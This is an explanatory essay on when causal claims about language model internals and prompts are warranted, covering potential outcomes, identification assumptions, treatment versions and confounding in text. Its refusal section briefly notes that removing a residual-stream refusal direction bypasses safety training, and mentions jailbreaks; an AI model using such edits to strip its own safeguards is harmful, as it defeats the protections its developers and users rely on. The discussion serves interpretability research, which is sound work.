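# When causal claims about language model internals and inputs are warranted

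## What a causal claim about a language model says

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers often explain these models' behavior in causal terms. They report, for example, that a word in the prompt makes an answer more polite, that a pattern in the network's internal numbers makes the model refuse a request, or that an early step in its written reasoning leads it to the wrong answer. Such claims are about what the output would have been if the word, pattern or step had been different, not only about what happened.

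Statisticians have studied causal claims since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of randomised experiments. The field is now called causal inference, and its textbook examples are medicines and job-training schemes. Researchers began applying it to the internals of language models much more recently, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs.

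### How a language model produces the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model whose weights Meta has published, has 128,256, according to *VASAE* (2026), which used both. A transformer looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

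From then on there is one running vector per token position, and the layers of the network (12 in the smaller model, 32 in the larger) update it in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions to it. Leaving out a normalising step, they are:

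x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head compares the vector at the current position with itself and the vectors at all earlier positions, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then applies a learned transformation to these vectors and adds their weighted average to the current position. Only attention heads move information between tokens. The feed-forward block, whose units are the neurons, works on each position separately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares each residual stream to a memory with addresses, where heads can fetch information from one place and store it in another.

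After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into a probability distribution. The model uses only the final position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no other position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The software then samples one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Sampling is the only element of chance. With the weights and the prompt fixed, the distribution is also fixed, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

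An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. A *component* is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. Since components only add to the residual stream, a researcher can easily remove or replace one addition and then run the later layers on the result.

### Reading activations and changing them

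Some interpretability methods intervene in a model's computation, while others only observe it. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual set-up, which uses two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, pastes in an activation from the first, and checks whether this restores the first prompt's answer. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or remove from activations to change the model's behaviour. It usually comes from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions.

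A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the activations, without changing anything in the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. The set typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept a person would recognise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats such features as candidates until somebody has tested both their meaning and their causal role.

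### Potential outcomes

Suppose someone with a headache takes an aspirin and the headache goes away. To say that the aspirin caused this is to compare two outcomes for the same person at the same time, one with the aspirin and one without. In the potential-outcomes framework, Y_i(1) is the outcome for a unit *i* under the treatment, Y_i(0) is its outcome under the alternative, and the effect on that unit is the difference, Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). A person can't both take the aspirin and not take it, so at least one of the two outcomes is unobserved. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, cites Paul Holland's term for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Skipping the aspirin at the next headache would not reveal the missing outcome. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the same person at two times counts as two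 units, each with its own missing outcome, and the first headache might have gone away without the aspirin.

For a language model, the unit could be a prompt. The treatment could be adding a certain steering vector at layer 15, as opposed to leaving the activations unchanged. The outcome could be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

Since individual effects usually can't be determined, most studies estimate the *average treatment effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over a stated population. Different sets of individual effects can produce the same average. An average effect of +0.1 on refusal could mean that the vector switched 10% of prompts from compliance to refusal and left the rest unchanged, or that it switched 40% from compliance to refusal and 30% from refusal to compliance.

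The average treatment effect is an *estimand*, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. The average refusal rate of prompts that already contain a certain word is a different estimand. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, marks the difference with the symbol "do". P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x.

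A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how much the observed difference between treated and untreated patients can differ from the causal effect. It has 500 patients and a drug that does harm on average, with an effect of about −0.5. When a perfect doctor, who knows every patient's response in advance, gives the drug only to those it will not hurt, the treated patients average 2.17 points higher than the untreated ones. When a clueless doctor flips a coin for each patient, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. The drug is the same in both cases, and only the rule for deciding who receives it changes.

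### What has to hold before data reveal an effect

*Identification* means showing that the available evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for the estimand. If two different effects would produce exactly the same data, a larger sample will not distinguish them.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2022) explains the four standard assumptions for the average treatment effect using the example of an online forum. Users can show a male or female icon next to their posts, and the forum's owners want to know whether the female icon causes a post to get fewer "likes".

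The first assumption is *no confounding*, which means that the posts with the two icons don't differ in anything else that affects likes, or that the analyst has measured and adjusted for every such difference. Suppose experienced users are more likely to have changed the default male icon and also write more popular posts. In an invented example, experienced users' posts get 20 likes and newcomers' posts get 5, whatever the icon. Experienced users write 80% of the posts with a female icon and 20% of those with a male one. Posts with a female icon then average 17 likes and those with a male icon average 8, a gap of nine likes even though the icon has no effect. Comparing posts within each group of users reduces the gap to zero.

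That comparison needs posts with both icons in both groups. This is the second assumption, *overlap*, which requires every treatment to be possible at every value of the variables the analyst adjusts for. If newcomers can never change the default icon, none of their posts will have a female icon, and the analyst can't learn from any amount of data how their posts would have done with one.

*Consistency* requires that the treatment have only one version, or versions with the same effect. If the female icon comes in red and blue, and red attracts more likes, then "the effect of the female icon" depends on the colour and has no single value. The fourth condition, *no interference*, is that one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment another unit gets. Flu vaccination violates it, because a person whose friends are vaccinated is less likely to catch flu, whether or not that person is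 vaccinated. In 1980 the statistician Donald Rubin combined these two conditions as the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA.

With all four in place, a short derivation in Feder and colleagues leads from an outcome nobody has seen in full to quantities anyone can count. Write T for the treatment a unit actually got, *a* for one particular treatment, Y for the observed outcome and X for the variables the analyst adjusts for:

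E[Y(a)] = E_X[ E[Y(a) | X] ]

= E_X[ E[Y(a) | X, T = a] ]

= E_X[ E[Y | X, T = a] ]

The first line splits the population by X and averages over the groups. The second uses the absence of confounding, which means that within a group, the units that got treatment *a* are no different from the rest, so their average can be used for the whole group. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the observed one, which leaves only observed quantities. Overlap guarantees that each group contains units that got treatment *a*.

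Assigning the treatment by coin flip guarantees the first two assumptions but not the other two. If a trial of icons treats red and blue icons as the same treatment, it still estimates an average effect over whatever mix of colours it used, even when it is perfectly randomised. Randomising also doesn't prevent readers who like one post from being less likely to like the next.

### Three kinds of claim about refusal

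Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and interpretability researchers often use the mechanisms behind these refusals as a test case. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) traces the recent history. In 2024, researchers identified a single direction in the residual stream. Removing it bypasses the safety training, and adding it causes the model to refuse. Later work found several such directions, and found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

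Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question on one rung requires evidence from that rung or a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, with a quite different claim on each rung.

The claim that *a probe can decode refusal at this layer* is a claim about association, P(y | x). A researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and trains a probe that predicts the refusals from the layer's activations with high accuracy. This supports the conclusion that the layer contains information that predicts refusal, but not that the layer computes the refusal or that anything later in the network uses the information. Something earlier in the network may affect both the activations at this layer and the refusal. Harmfulness is an obvious candidate, since most prompts that models refuse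 are harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the harmfulness direction in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (a cosine of 0.16). A probe labeled "refusal" might be detecting harmfulness instead.

The second claim, that *changing this activation changes refusal*, belongs on the rung of intervention, P(y | do(x)). To test it, a researcher adds a vector or replaces an activation, then compares the refusal rate with the rate under no change or a different change. If the rates differ, intervening at this point changes refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues stress that other parts of the network may be just as able to produce refusals, so the result does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism. They also stress that it gives no assurance about kinds of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get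 around a model's training) that the test did not include.

The choice of comparison matters a great deal on this rung. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports an experiment in which adding a harm direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct flipped 23% of the model's judgements. In a test that matched the vectors' lengths and used a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped none. The causal claim now rests on results from Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, where 33% had flipped.

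The third claim is about a single case, such as *this change would have made the model refuse that prompt*. For example, after a jailbreak has made the model give a harmful answer, someone might ask which change to the activations would have led to a refusal. In Pearl's symbols this is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that outcome y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ did occur. A good answer supports a conclusion about that one pass through the network. Applying it to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the system depend on one another.

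An average effect from the second rung cannot settle a question on the third. For example, the vector with an average effect of +0.1 may never turn a refusal into compliance, or it may do so for 30% of prompts. The refusal rates with and without the vector are the same in both cases. The cases differ in how the outcomes with and without the vector are paired for each prompt. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) accordingly restates the ladder as a move from separate distributions of potential outcomes to their joint distribution. Imbens notes that for people this joint distribution cannot be determined even in principle, so data can at best put bounds on most third-rung quantities.

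### Why full access does not settle the matter

Pearl separates the second and third rungs because nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who have already taken the drug. Anyone who has a language model's weights can read every one of them, set any activation to any value, and run the same prompt twice with the same random draws, once with the change and once without. The first run does not affect the second, so both potential outcomes can be observed. This never happens in medicine, though researchers disagree about how far it answers third-rung questions. Confounding and lack of overlap also seem to vanish, since the experimenter decides which runs get the treatment and can give it to all of them. Causal inference about a model is still not trivial, but these advantages help explain why Zhang and colleagues, in their survey, call ablation and patching "rigorously causal" and name the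 computation required as the main drawback.

An intervention experiment can fully answer a narrow enough question. For example, a computer can calculate in minutes exactly how replacing one set of 4,096 numbers with another changes a token's probability, on average over a given set of 500 prompts. Hardly anyone wants to know that for its own sake. People care about claims such as "the model refuses because it has registered that the request is harmful", and the experiment falls short of establishing these in two ways.

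An experimenter who edits a model's activations knows exactly which numbers changed, but not what they represent. A vector that raises the refusal rate may shift harmfulness, tone and topic all at once, in which case "increasing refusal" is a treatment with several versions. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a working steering vector a control handle, meaning that it can change the behaviour without showing that the model itself has a variable in that place. Prompt edits have the same problem, since making a request more polite usually makes it longer as well. Full access to the weights secures the two assumptions that random assignment would also secure, but it does not secure consistency, which requires a well-defined treatment.

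The result of an intervention may not show how the model works when nobody is intervening. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) separates the question of what changed under an intervention from the question of why that change identifies one mechanism rather than another. A measured effect answers only the first. An activation of all zeros may be a state that no ordinary text would produce, and how later layers respond to it may have little to do with how they process ordinary text. Ferrando and colleagues warn of this, and also of self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for the missing one. So if a researcher ablates a head and the answer stays the same, the head may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed until it was ablated and other components compensated.

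## Defining the cause precisely

By the consistency condition, if someone took an aspirin and died, then death was that person's outcome under aspirin. Miguel Hernán and James Robins show in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) that this condition has two requirements. First, the potential outcome Y(a) must have a definite meaning, so the treatment *a* must be described in detail. Second, the units recorded as treated must have received that treatment, rather than something else with the same name.

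### Does water kill?

*Does Water Kill?* (Hernán, 2016) argues that some causal questions epidemiologists take for granted have no definite meaning. The title refers to the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to drinking water. "Does drinking water kill?" has no answer as stated. *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019) lists the details needed to make it answerable: how much water (a swig), from where (the Broad Street pump), when (between 31 August and 10 September), compared with what (drinking only from other pumps), and what happens next (no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts).

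"Obesity causes death" is vague in the same way. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains it by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he doesn't. So the question of whether Zeus would survive gaining 20 kg has no single answer, because it depends on how he gains the weight. People can only change their weight by changing something else, and diet and exercise also affect the heart in ways that don't involve weight.

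No description is ever complete, and it doesn't have to be. A trial of running need not specify whether people run clockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. Hernán and Robins say we don't know that no important vagueness is left, because experts decide on current evidence and later evidence may prove them wrong. Even a written protocol can leave out something important. In one of their examples, two randomised trials test the same operation on identical populations. Almost nobody dies in the first, which gives high-risk patients to experienced surgeons, but many high-risk patients die in the second, which assigns surgeons without regard to risk.

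Whether a description of a cause is good enough also depends on the outcome. How an applicant became obese may not matter to an employer who sees only a photograph, so "the effect of obesity on getting an interview" can be clear even though "the effect of obesity on heart attacks" is not.

### Politeness and truthfulness

Take the claim that politeness raises compliance, meaning that a language model carries out more requests when the user is polite. A researcher could test it in several ways:

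- add "please" to the end of each request
- remove insults from rude requests
- have another language model rewrite each request in a formal style
- tell the model in advance that the user is courteous
- add a steering vector computed from polite and rude prompts

Adding "please" to a request, rewriting it formally and removing an insult from it could easily have different effects on a model's response. Adding "please" changes almost nothing else in the request. A formal rewrite makes the request longer and may suggest that a professional is asking, which could make the model more likely to help with a medical question and more likely to treat a vague one as suspicious. Removing an insult also removes evidence of hostility.

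The claim that an attention head makes the model truthful is even less precise. A researcher could set the head's output to zero, set it to its average, replace it with its output from a run in which the model answered truthfully, or double it. "Truthful" could mean answering quiz questions correctly, admitting ignorance, or not asserting things that the model elsewhere treats as false. A head that copies names from earlier in the text might improve quiz scores without making the model more or less likely to admit ignorance. Four interventions and three outcomes make twelve estimands, and the claim doesn't specify which one is meant. Each can be stated clearly. For example, "Setting this head's output to zero lowers quiz accuracy by three points on these prompts" leaves little room for hidden versions. The result becomes vague when someone summarises it as a claim about truthfulness.

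Like the trial of red and blue icons, a study that lumps versions together still estimates an average over its own mix. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment *a* in version *k*, and K(a) for the version that a unit would get if assigned to *a*. In a randomised study, the ordinary difference between the groups estimates

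E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))].

Suppose "please" raises compliance by 4 percentage points and formal rewriting lowers it by 6. The average effect of politeness will be +2 points in a study that uses "please" for 80% of its polite prompts and formal rewriting for the rest, but −2 points in a study that uses "please" for 40%. Neither estimate is wrong, and collecting more prompts in the same proportions won't make them agree.

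Without randomisation, the analyst faces an extra source of confounding and has to adjust for anything that influences both whether a unit gets the treatment and which version it gets, even if it affects the outcome in no other way. A user's native language might be such a variable. Lundberg points out that what looks like one treatment working differently in different groups may be different treatments. If politeness seems to work in Japanese but not in English, the model may respond differently to politeness in the two languages, or the prompts may express politeness differently.

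### Does the effect depend on the means?

Judea Pearl thinks Hernán's standard is a mistake. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and changes nothing else except what responds to obesity. It doesn't refer to diet or exercise, so the side effects of dieting don't make the effect of obesity undefined. One can change the pressure in a tyre only by changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, yet nobody objects to talk of how tyre pressure affects the ride. In Pearl's framework, consistency is a theorem rather than an assumption.

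*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, under Hernán's standard, states such as obesity and high blood pressure could no longer count as causes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* replies that an intervention has to be specific but need not be feasible. Feasibility is rarely an obstacle with language models. An experimenter can perform even Pearl's ideal intervention on an activation by setting the vector.

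Politeness is harder, because nobody can change how polite a sentence is without changing its wording. Total cholesterol seems a better comparison than tyre pressure. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a trial that uses diet to keep total cholesterol high in one group and medium in the other. Patients in the medium group are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of LDL, which harms the arteries, and HDL, which protects them. Very different mixtures of the two can give the same total, so setting the total has no single effect, even without confounding.

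Whether politeness is like pressure or like cholesterol depends on whether the model responds in the same way to different wordings that are equally polite, which an experiment can test. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal for trials that randomly assign people to several weight-loss programmes, each working by a different mechanism, and check whether their health improves by similar amounts. If it does, weight loss itself becomes a more plausible cause. Similarly, if all five edits listed above raised compliance by about the same amount, the case for politeness would be stronger, though the edits might still share some side effect. If the results differed, the researcher should report the effect of each edit separately.

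### Reber's argument that causal variables are subjective

David Reber, an interpretability researcher, draws a more radical conclusion in the essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Causal inference needs well-defined variables that can vary separately. Without them there are no potential outcomes to compare and no causal graph to draw.
2. The formalism neither supplies these variables nor shows that a given choice is right.
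3. Only a person who looks at examples can judge whether a variable means what the researcher thinks it means.

Reber concludes that every causal variable is a subjective choice. Each choice also determines which hypotheses a study can express, so a study can at most rule out a few of the hypotheses its variables allow.

The essay's remedy comes from the statistician David Freedman, who argued in 1991 that no statistical technique replaces "shoe leather", the work of finding out how the data came about. Freedman's example was Snow, who went door to door to learn which company supplied each household with water. Reber recommends three kinds of shoe leather for language models. First, researchers should define each variable in plain words and have a language model apply the definition to texts. "Helpfulness" is one variable, and "answering the request without increasing the provider's liability"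 is another. Second, people should label samples by hand to check that the variables and interventions are what they are supposed to be. Third, researchers should publish the labelling procedure, which Reber considers more valuable than publishing the code.

This is good advice, but having a language model apply a written definition makes a measurement repeatable, not necessarily correct. Reber suggests that a critic could audit a hundred samples. Even if all hundred labels are right, the judge could still have an error rate of 3%, since a judge with that rate would pass such an audit about one time in twenty. A politeness score also doesn't measure what else an edit changed. Reber and colleagues ran into this problem when they used language models to rewrite texts, and had to develop a correction for the bias the rewrites introduced.

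### How far the argument goes

Causal inference needs variables. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock conclude in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that causality is relative to a model, so researchers have to justify the model they choose. Every activation in a neural network is a precise variable, but researchers lack precise variables that also match a human concept.

Dong agrees with Reber that the standard causal framework has no procedure for checking a choice of variables, and regards the choice as a practical matter that depends on the study's aims. Experiments can still show that a choice is bad, without relying on intuitions about what "politeness" means. If two ways of setting a variable to the same value have different effects, the variable combines versions that need to be separated.

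Unsupervised methods, such as sparse autoencoders, look for variables in data without human labels. In a discussion below the essay, Reber says that someone must still choose how to represent the data and what properties the variables must have, such as statistical independence. He adds that people then judge these choices by whether the output looks right in familiar cases. His first point is supported by proofs, cited by Joshi and colleagues, that unsupervised methods can't recover the underlying variables without additional assumptions. The mapping between network and algorithm must also be restricted, since a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

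Causal representation learning tries to state sufficient assumptions and prove what follows from them. It usually needs data from several interventions on the underlying variables. One of its methods, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't recover them separately.

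Reber dismisses the field in a footnote because its structural assumptions come before any data. That seems too quick, since critics can dispute an explicit assumption and sometimes check it, for instance by looking for pairs in which the sentiment changes and the topic doesn't. But the method can't determine which of the variables it recovers should be called "sentiment". People still have to decide that, so Reber is right about the names but less clearly right about the variables themselves.

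The word "subjective" can also mean either that researchers choose the question or that their opinions affect the answer. Choosing the variables is subjective only in the first sense. A study that VanderWeele and Hernan use as an illustration followed 229 older adults in Chicago and measured loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80. They split the group at 35 and estimated that high loneliness raised later depression scores by 2.44 points on a 60-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85), on the strong assumption that there was no unmeasured confounding. Splitting at 45 would have defined a different effect, but once the threshold is fixed, the effect doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the same way, once a researcher has fixed the definition of politeness, the edits, the alternative and the set of prompts, the effect is a fact about the model, and a colleague who dislikes the definition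 will get the same number. Researchers can still bias the published answer by trying ten definitions and reporting the one with the largest effect, which is a good reason to write the definition down first.

### Tokens, sentences or steps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether to look for causes among the tokens, sentences or longer steps of that reasoning. Reber treats this choice as another subjective judgement.

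The size of the unit can change the result. Suppose a model works out that a journey takes 51 minutes and gives the figure in two sentences of the same step. Changing one "51" may have no effect, because the model can still read the other. Deleting the whole step removes both and may change the answer. The two results are compatible because they concern different treatments. Reber's remark that "granularity is not validity" means that smaller units make the treatment more exact but not more meaningful.

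Still, evidence can help a researcher choose whether to define the cause as a step's content or its exact wording. The researcher could replace the step with each of several paraphrases. If the final answer stays the same across paraphrases but changes when the step's content changes, the researcher can reasonably speak of the effect of the content. If paraphrasing alone changes the answer, the step has several versions, and the researcher needs to specify the wording. Deciding what counts as a paraphrase takes judgment, but the model's response to each one can be observed.

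### Determinism and variables linked by definition

Reber also doubts that a neural network counts as a well-formed causal model without an extension such as the one in *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023). Structural causal models, the equations behind Pearl's framework, supposedly require random noise from outside the system, but a neural network's computations are deterministic.

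The standard definition of a causal model, as Beckers and colleagues review it, requires *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables, whose values follow from equations. It does not require noise. If the equations contain no loops, the exogenous values determine all the others. A language model fits this definition because its prompt is exogenous and its activations are endogenous. Setting an activation means replacing its equation with a constant.

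Determinism causes a problem for purely observational studies. The prompt fixes every activation, so an analyst who adjusts for the entire prompt has no overlap, meaning no runs that share a prompt but differ in the activation. Intervening on the activation solves this by producing such runs.

Standard causal models let a researcher set every variable independently, which makes no sense when some are linked by definition. In a simplified model where total cholesterol is just LDL plus HDL, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. Beckers and colleagues extend these models with a list of permitted states and an operation that *disconnects* a variable from its equation, so that only that list restricts its value. To raise the total, a researcher must then state which components may change. Disconnecting LDL alone gives one definite result, but disconnecting both LDL and HDL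 makes the intervention ambiguous, because any mixture with the right total is allowed.

Another of their examples, a point on a plane, also applies to activations. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the origin, and we change its first coordinate to 4. Where it moves depends on what else stays fixed. It moves to (4, 4) if the second coordinate stays fixed, to about (4, 5.33) if its direction from the origin does, and to (4, 3) if its distance from the origin does.

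Suppose the value of a "refusal feature" is the activation's component along some direction. A researcher can set that value to 4 in several ways. Adding a steering vector in that direction changes the value and leaves the perpendicular part of the activation alone. Rescaling the whole activation, or rotating it without changing its overall length, can produce the same value. Later layers receive a different vector in each case and may respond differently, so a complete description of the treatment must state what stays fixed as well as the feature's new value.

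## Confounding between attributes of a text

Once researchers have defined politeness, they can collect polite and rude prompts and compare how often a model complies with each. But the two sets will probably differ in more than politeness. Polite writers may also give reasons, use full sentences and check their spelling, so their prompts may be longer and have fewer errors. The measured difference in compliance then includes the effects of length and spelling as well as the effect of politeness.

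### An example with length

Suppose the probability that a model complies with a request is

0.3 + 0.1 (if the prompt is polite) + 0.2 (if the prompt is long),

and that 80% of the polite prompts are long, but only 30% of the rude ones.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Rude | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

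A researcher who ignores length sees a gap of 0.20, twice the effect of politeness. The other half of the gap comes from length. Long prompts get 0.2 more compliance and are 50 percentage points more common in the polite group, so length adds 0.1 to the gap (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the percentages were reversed, both groups would average 0.46 and politeness would appear to have no effect.

Length is a confounder here, as users' experience was in the forum example, and comparing prompts of the same length solves the problem. But real texts differ in many other ways, and nobody has a full list of them.

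### Natural and isolated effects

The figure of 0.20 is still the right answer to one question. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish the *natural effect* of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from its *isolated effect*, which holds everything else in the text to the same distribution. Write Y(1, c) for the outcome of a polite text whose other attributes are c, and Y(0, c) for the outcome of a rude one. Then

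natural effect = E[Y(1, C₁)] − E[Y(0, C₀)]

isolated effect = E[Y(1, C\*) − Y(0, C\*)]

C₁ stands for the other attributes as they occur in polite texts, and C₀ for the same attributes as they occur in rude ones. C\* comes from a single distribution that the researcher chooses. In the example, the natural effect is 0.2 and the isolated effect is 0.1.

The natural effect is useful for predicting how a model will treat the polite and rude prompts that people actually send, while the isolated effect shows whether the model responds to politeness itself. For advice to users, the relevant estimate lies somewhere between the two, depending on what people change when they try to be polite. If they only add "please", 0.1 is the better guide, but if they also explain themselves at length, the effect may be closer to 0.2.

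The same researchers had earlier preferred the natural effect. In *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) point out that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would mean. Their later paper gives a case where the isolated effect matters more. If machine-generated texts with factual errors also tend to be inflammatory, someone who wants to reduce the harm has to know whether to act on the errors, the inflammatory language or both.

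The isolated effect can also depend on the distribution chosen for C\*. Suppose 55% of all prompts and 80% of polite prompts are long, and politeness adds 0.2 to compliance for long prompts but nothing for short ones. The isolated effect is then 0.11 if C\* matches the whole collection and 0.16 if it matches the polite prompts. A study that reports an isolated effect therefore needs to state which texts it averaged over.

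### The overlap trap

Adjusting for the entire text fails as a way to control for its other attributes, because the text also contains the attribute whose effect is being estimated. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) explains this problem using the example of whether polite emails get faster replies. Two emails with exactly the same text are either both polite or both rude, so overlap fails and no polite email can be compared with a rude one that has the same text.

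In practice, analysts usually adjust for an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. A detailed embedding reveals a text's politeness almost as reliably as the text itself does, which reduces overlap. A cruder embedding preserves overlap but may omit something that affects the outcome. Lin and colleagues call this the trade-off between *fidelity* and *overlap*.

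Weighting, a common method of adjustment, counts each text in inverse proportion to the probability of its treatment given the variables the analyst adjusts for. In the length example, if half of all prompts are polite, then 22% of short prompts and 73% of long ones are polite, so a polite short prompt counts about 4.5 times and a polite long one about 1.4 times. With these weights, polite and rude prompts have the same mix of lengths, and the difference between them is 0.1. But if a polite text has only a 1% estimated probability of being polite given its embedding, that text counts 100 times, and a handful of such texts can determine the result.

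### Adjusting for only part of the text

Researchers have tried several ways of keeping the parts of a text that cause confounding while discarding the parts that only reveal the treatment.

Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, start from the difference between what a writer intends and what a reader perceives. The treatment is an instruction to the writer, such as "write politely". The outcome depends on the reader, who notices whether the text is polite and also notices other things, such as its topic. The analyst needs to adjust only for these other things. This gives the right effect under three assumptions:

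- the text contains every confounder
- readers perceive the politeness that writers intend
- whatever else a reader notices, the text could still have been either polite or rude

Analysts rarely know what readers perceived, so they label the texts with a classifier or a word list. Pryzant and colleagues prove that mistakes in these labels shrink the estimated effect. If 10% of the texts labelled polite are really rude, and 10% of those labelled rude are polite, a true effect of politeness of 0.1 is estimated as 0.08. The mistakes can't reverse the sign of the effect as long as the labels are better than chance, politeness doesn't help some texts and hurt others, and the analyst has adjusted for the confounding parts of the text.

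Their method, TextCause, first trains a classifier to find texts that the word list missed. It then trains a language model to predict the outcome of each text twice, once as if it had the attribute and once as if it didn't, and averages the differences. They tested it on 17,000 Amazon reviews of music products with simulated clicks, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. In eight settings, this effect ranged from about 8 to 19 percentage points. The unadjusted estimate was off by 3.6 points on average, and TextCause's by 0.4. In a harder test, the true effect was −15 points. Adjusting for the type of product but not the text gave +6.3, while TextCause gave +0.5, with a standard error of 1.3, so it removed the misleading positive effect but did not find the negative one. When the labels were less than 80% accurate, no method they tried could reliably recover the true effect.

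TextCause has to predict the outcome a polite text would have had if it had been rude, though no such text is in the data. Gui and Veitch show that estimates of this kind are accurate only if the prediction model improves very quickly as the data grow, which is hard to achieve with a large neural network. Their solution is to train a similar model but adjust only for its two predictions for each text, the expected outcome if polite and if rude.

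In the length example, a perfect model would predict 0.4 if polite and 0.3 if rude for every short prompt, and 0.6 and 0.5 for every long one. The pair of predictions depends on a prompt's length but not on whether it is polite. Each pair therefore occurs among both polite and rude prompts, so overlap holds, and comparing polite and rude prompts with the same pair gives an effect of 0.1. The method still assumes that the text contains all the confounders and that readers perceive what writers intend. Overlap must also hold for the confounding part of the text. If every polite text were long and every rude one short, no summary of the text could separate the effect of politeness from that of length.

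Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes and a true effect of either 1 or 0. Their estimates were off by 0.002 to 0.114 on average, depending on the setting, while using the predictions alone, as TextCause does, gave errors of 0.076 to 0.563. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of simulations, compared with 0% to 2% for intervals from the predictions alone.

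Both groups also studied complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to see whether politeness makes a company more likely to respond within 15 days. Pryzant and colleagues estimated that it raises the chance by 3.0 percentage points before adjusting for the text and 10.3 after. Gui and Veitch, following the same procedure, got −3.8 points before and +20.0 after. The adjusted figures could differ because Gui and Veitch's is an average over polite complaints only. But the unadjusted figures are simple differences between averages, so they should have matched if both groups had used the same complaints and labels. The results suggest that adjusting for the text matters a great deal here, but without a randomised trial to check against, they don't establish that either adjusted figure is correct.

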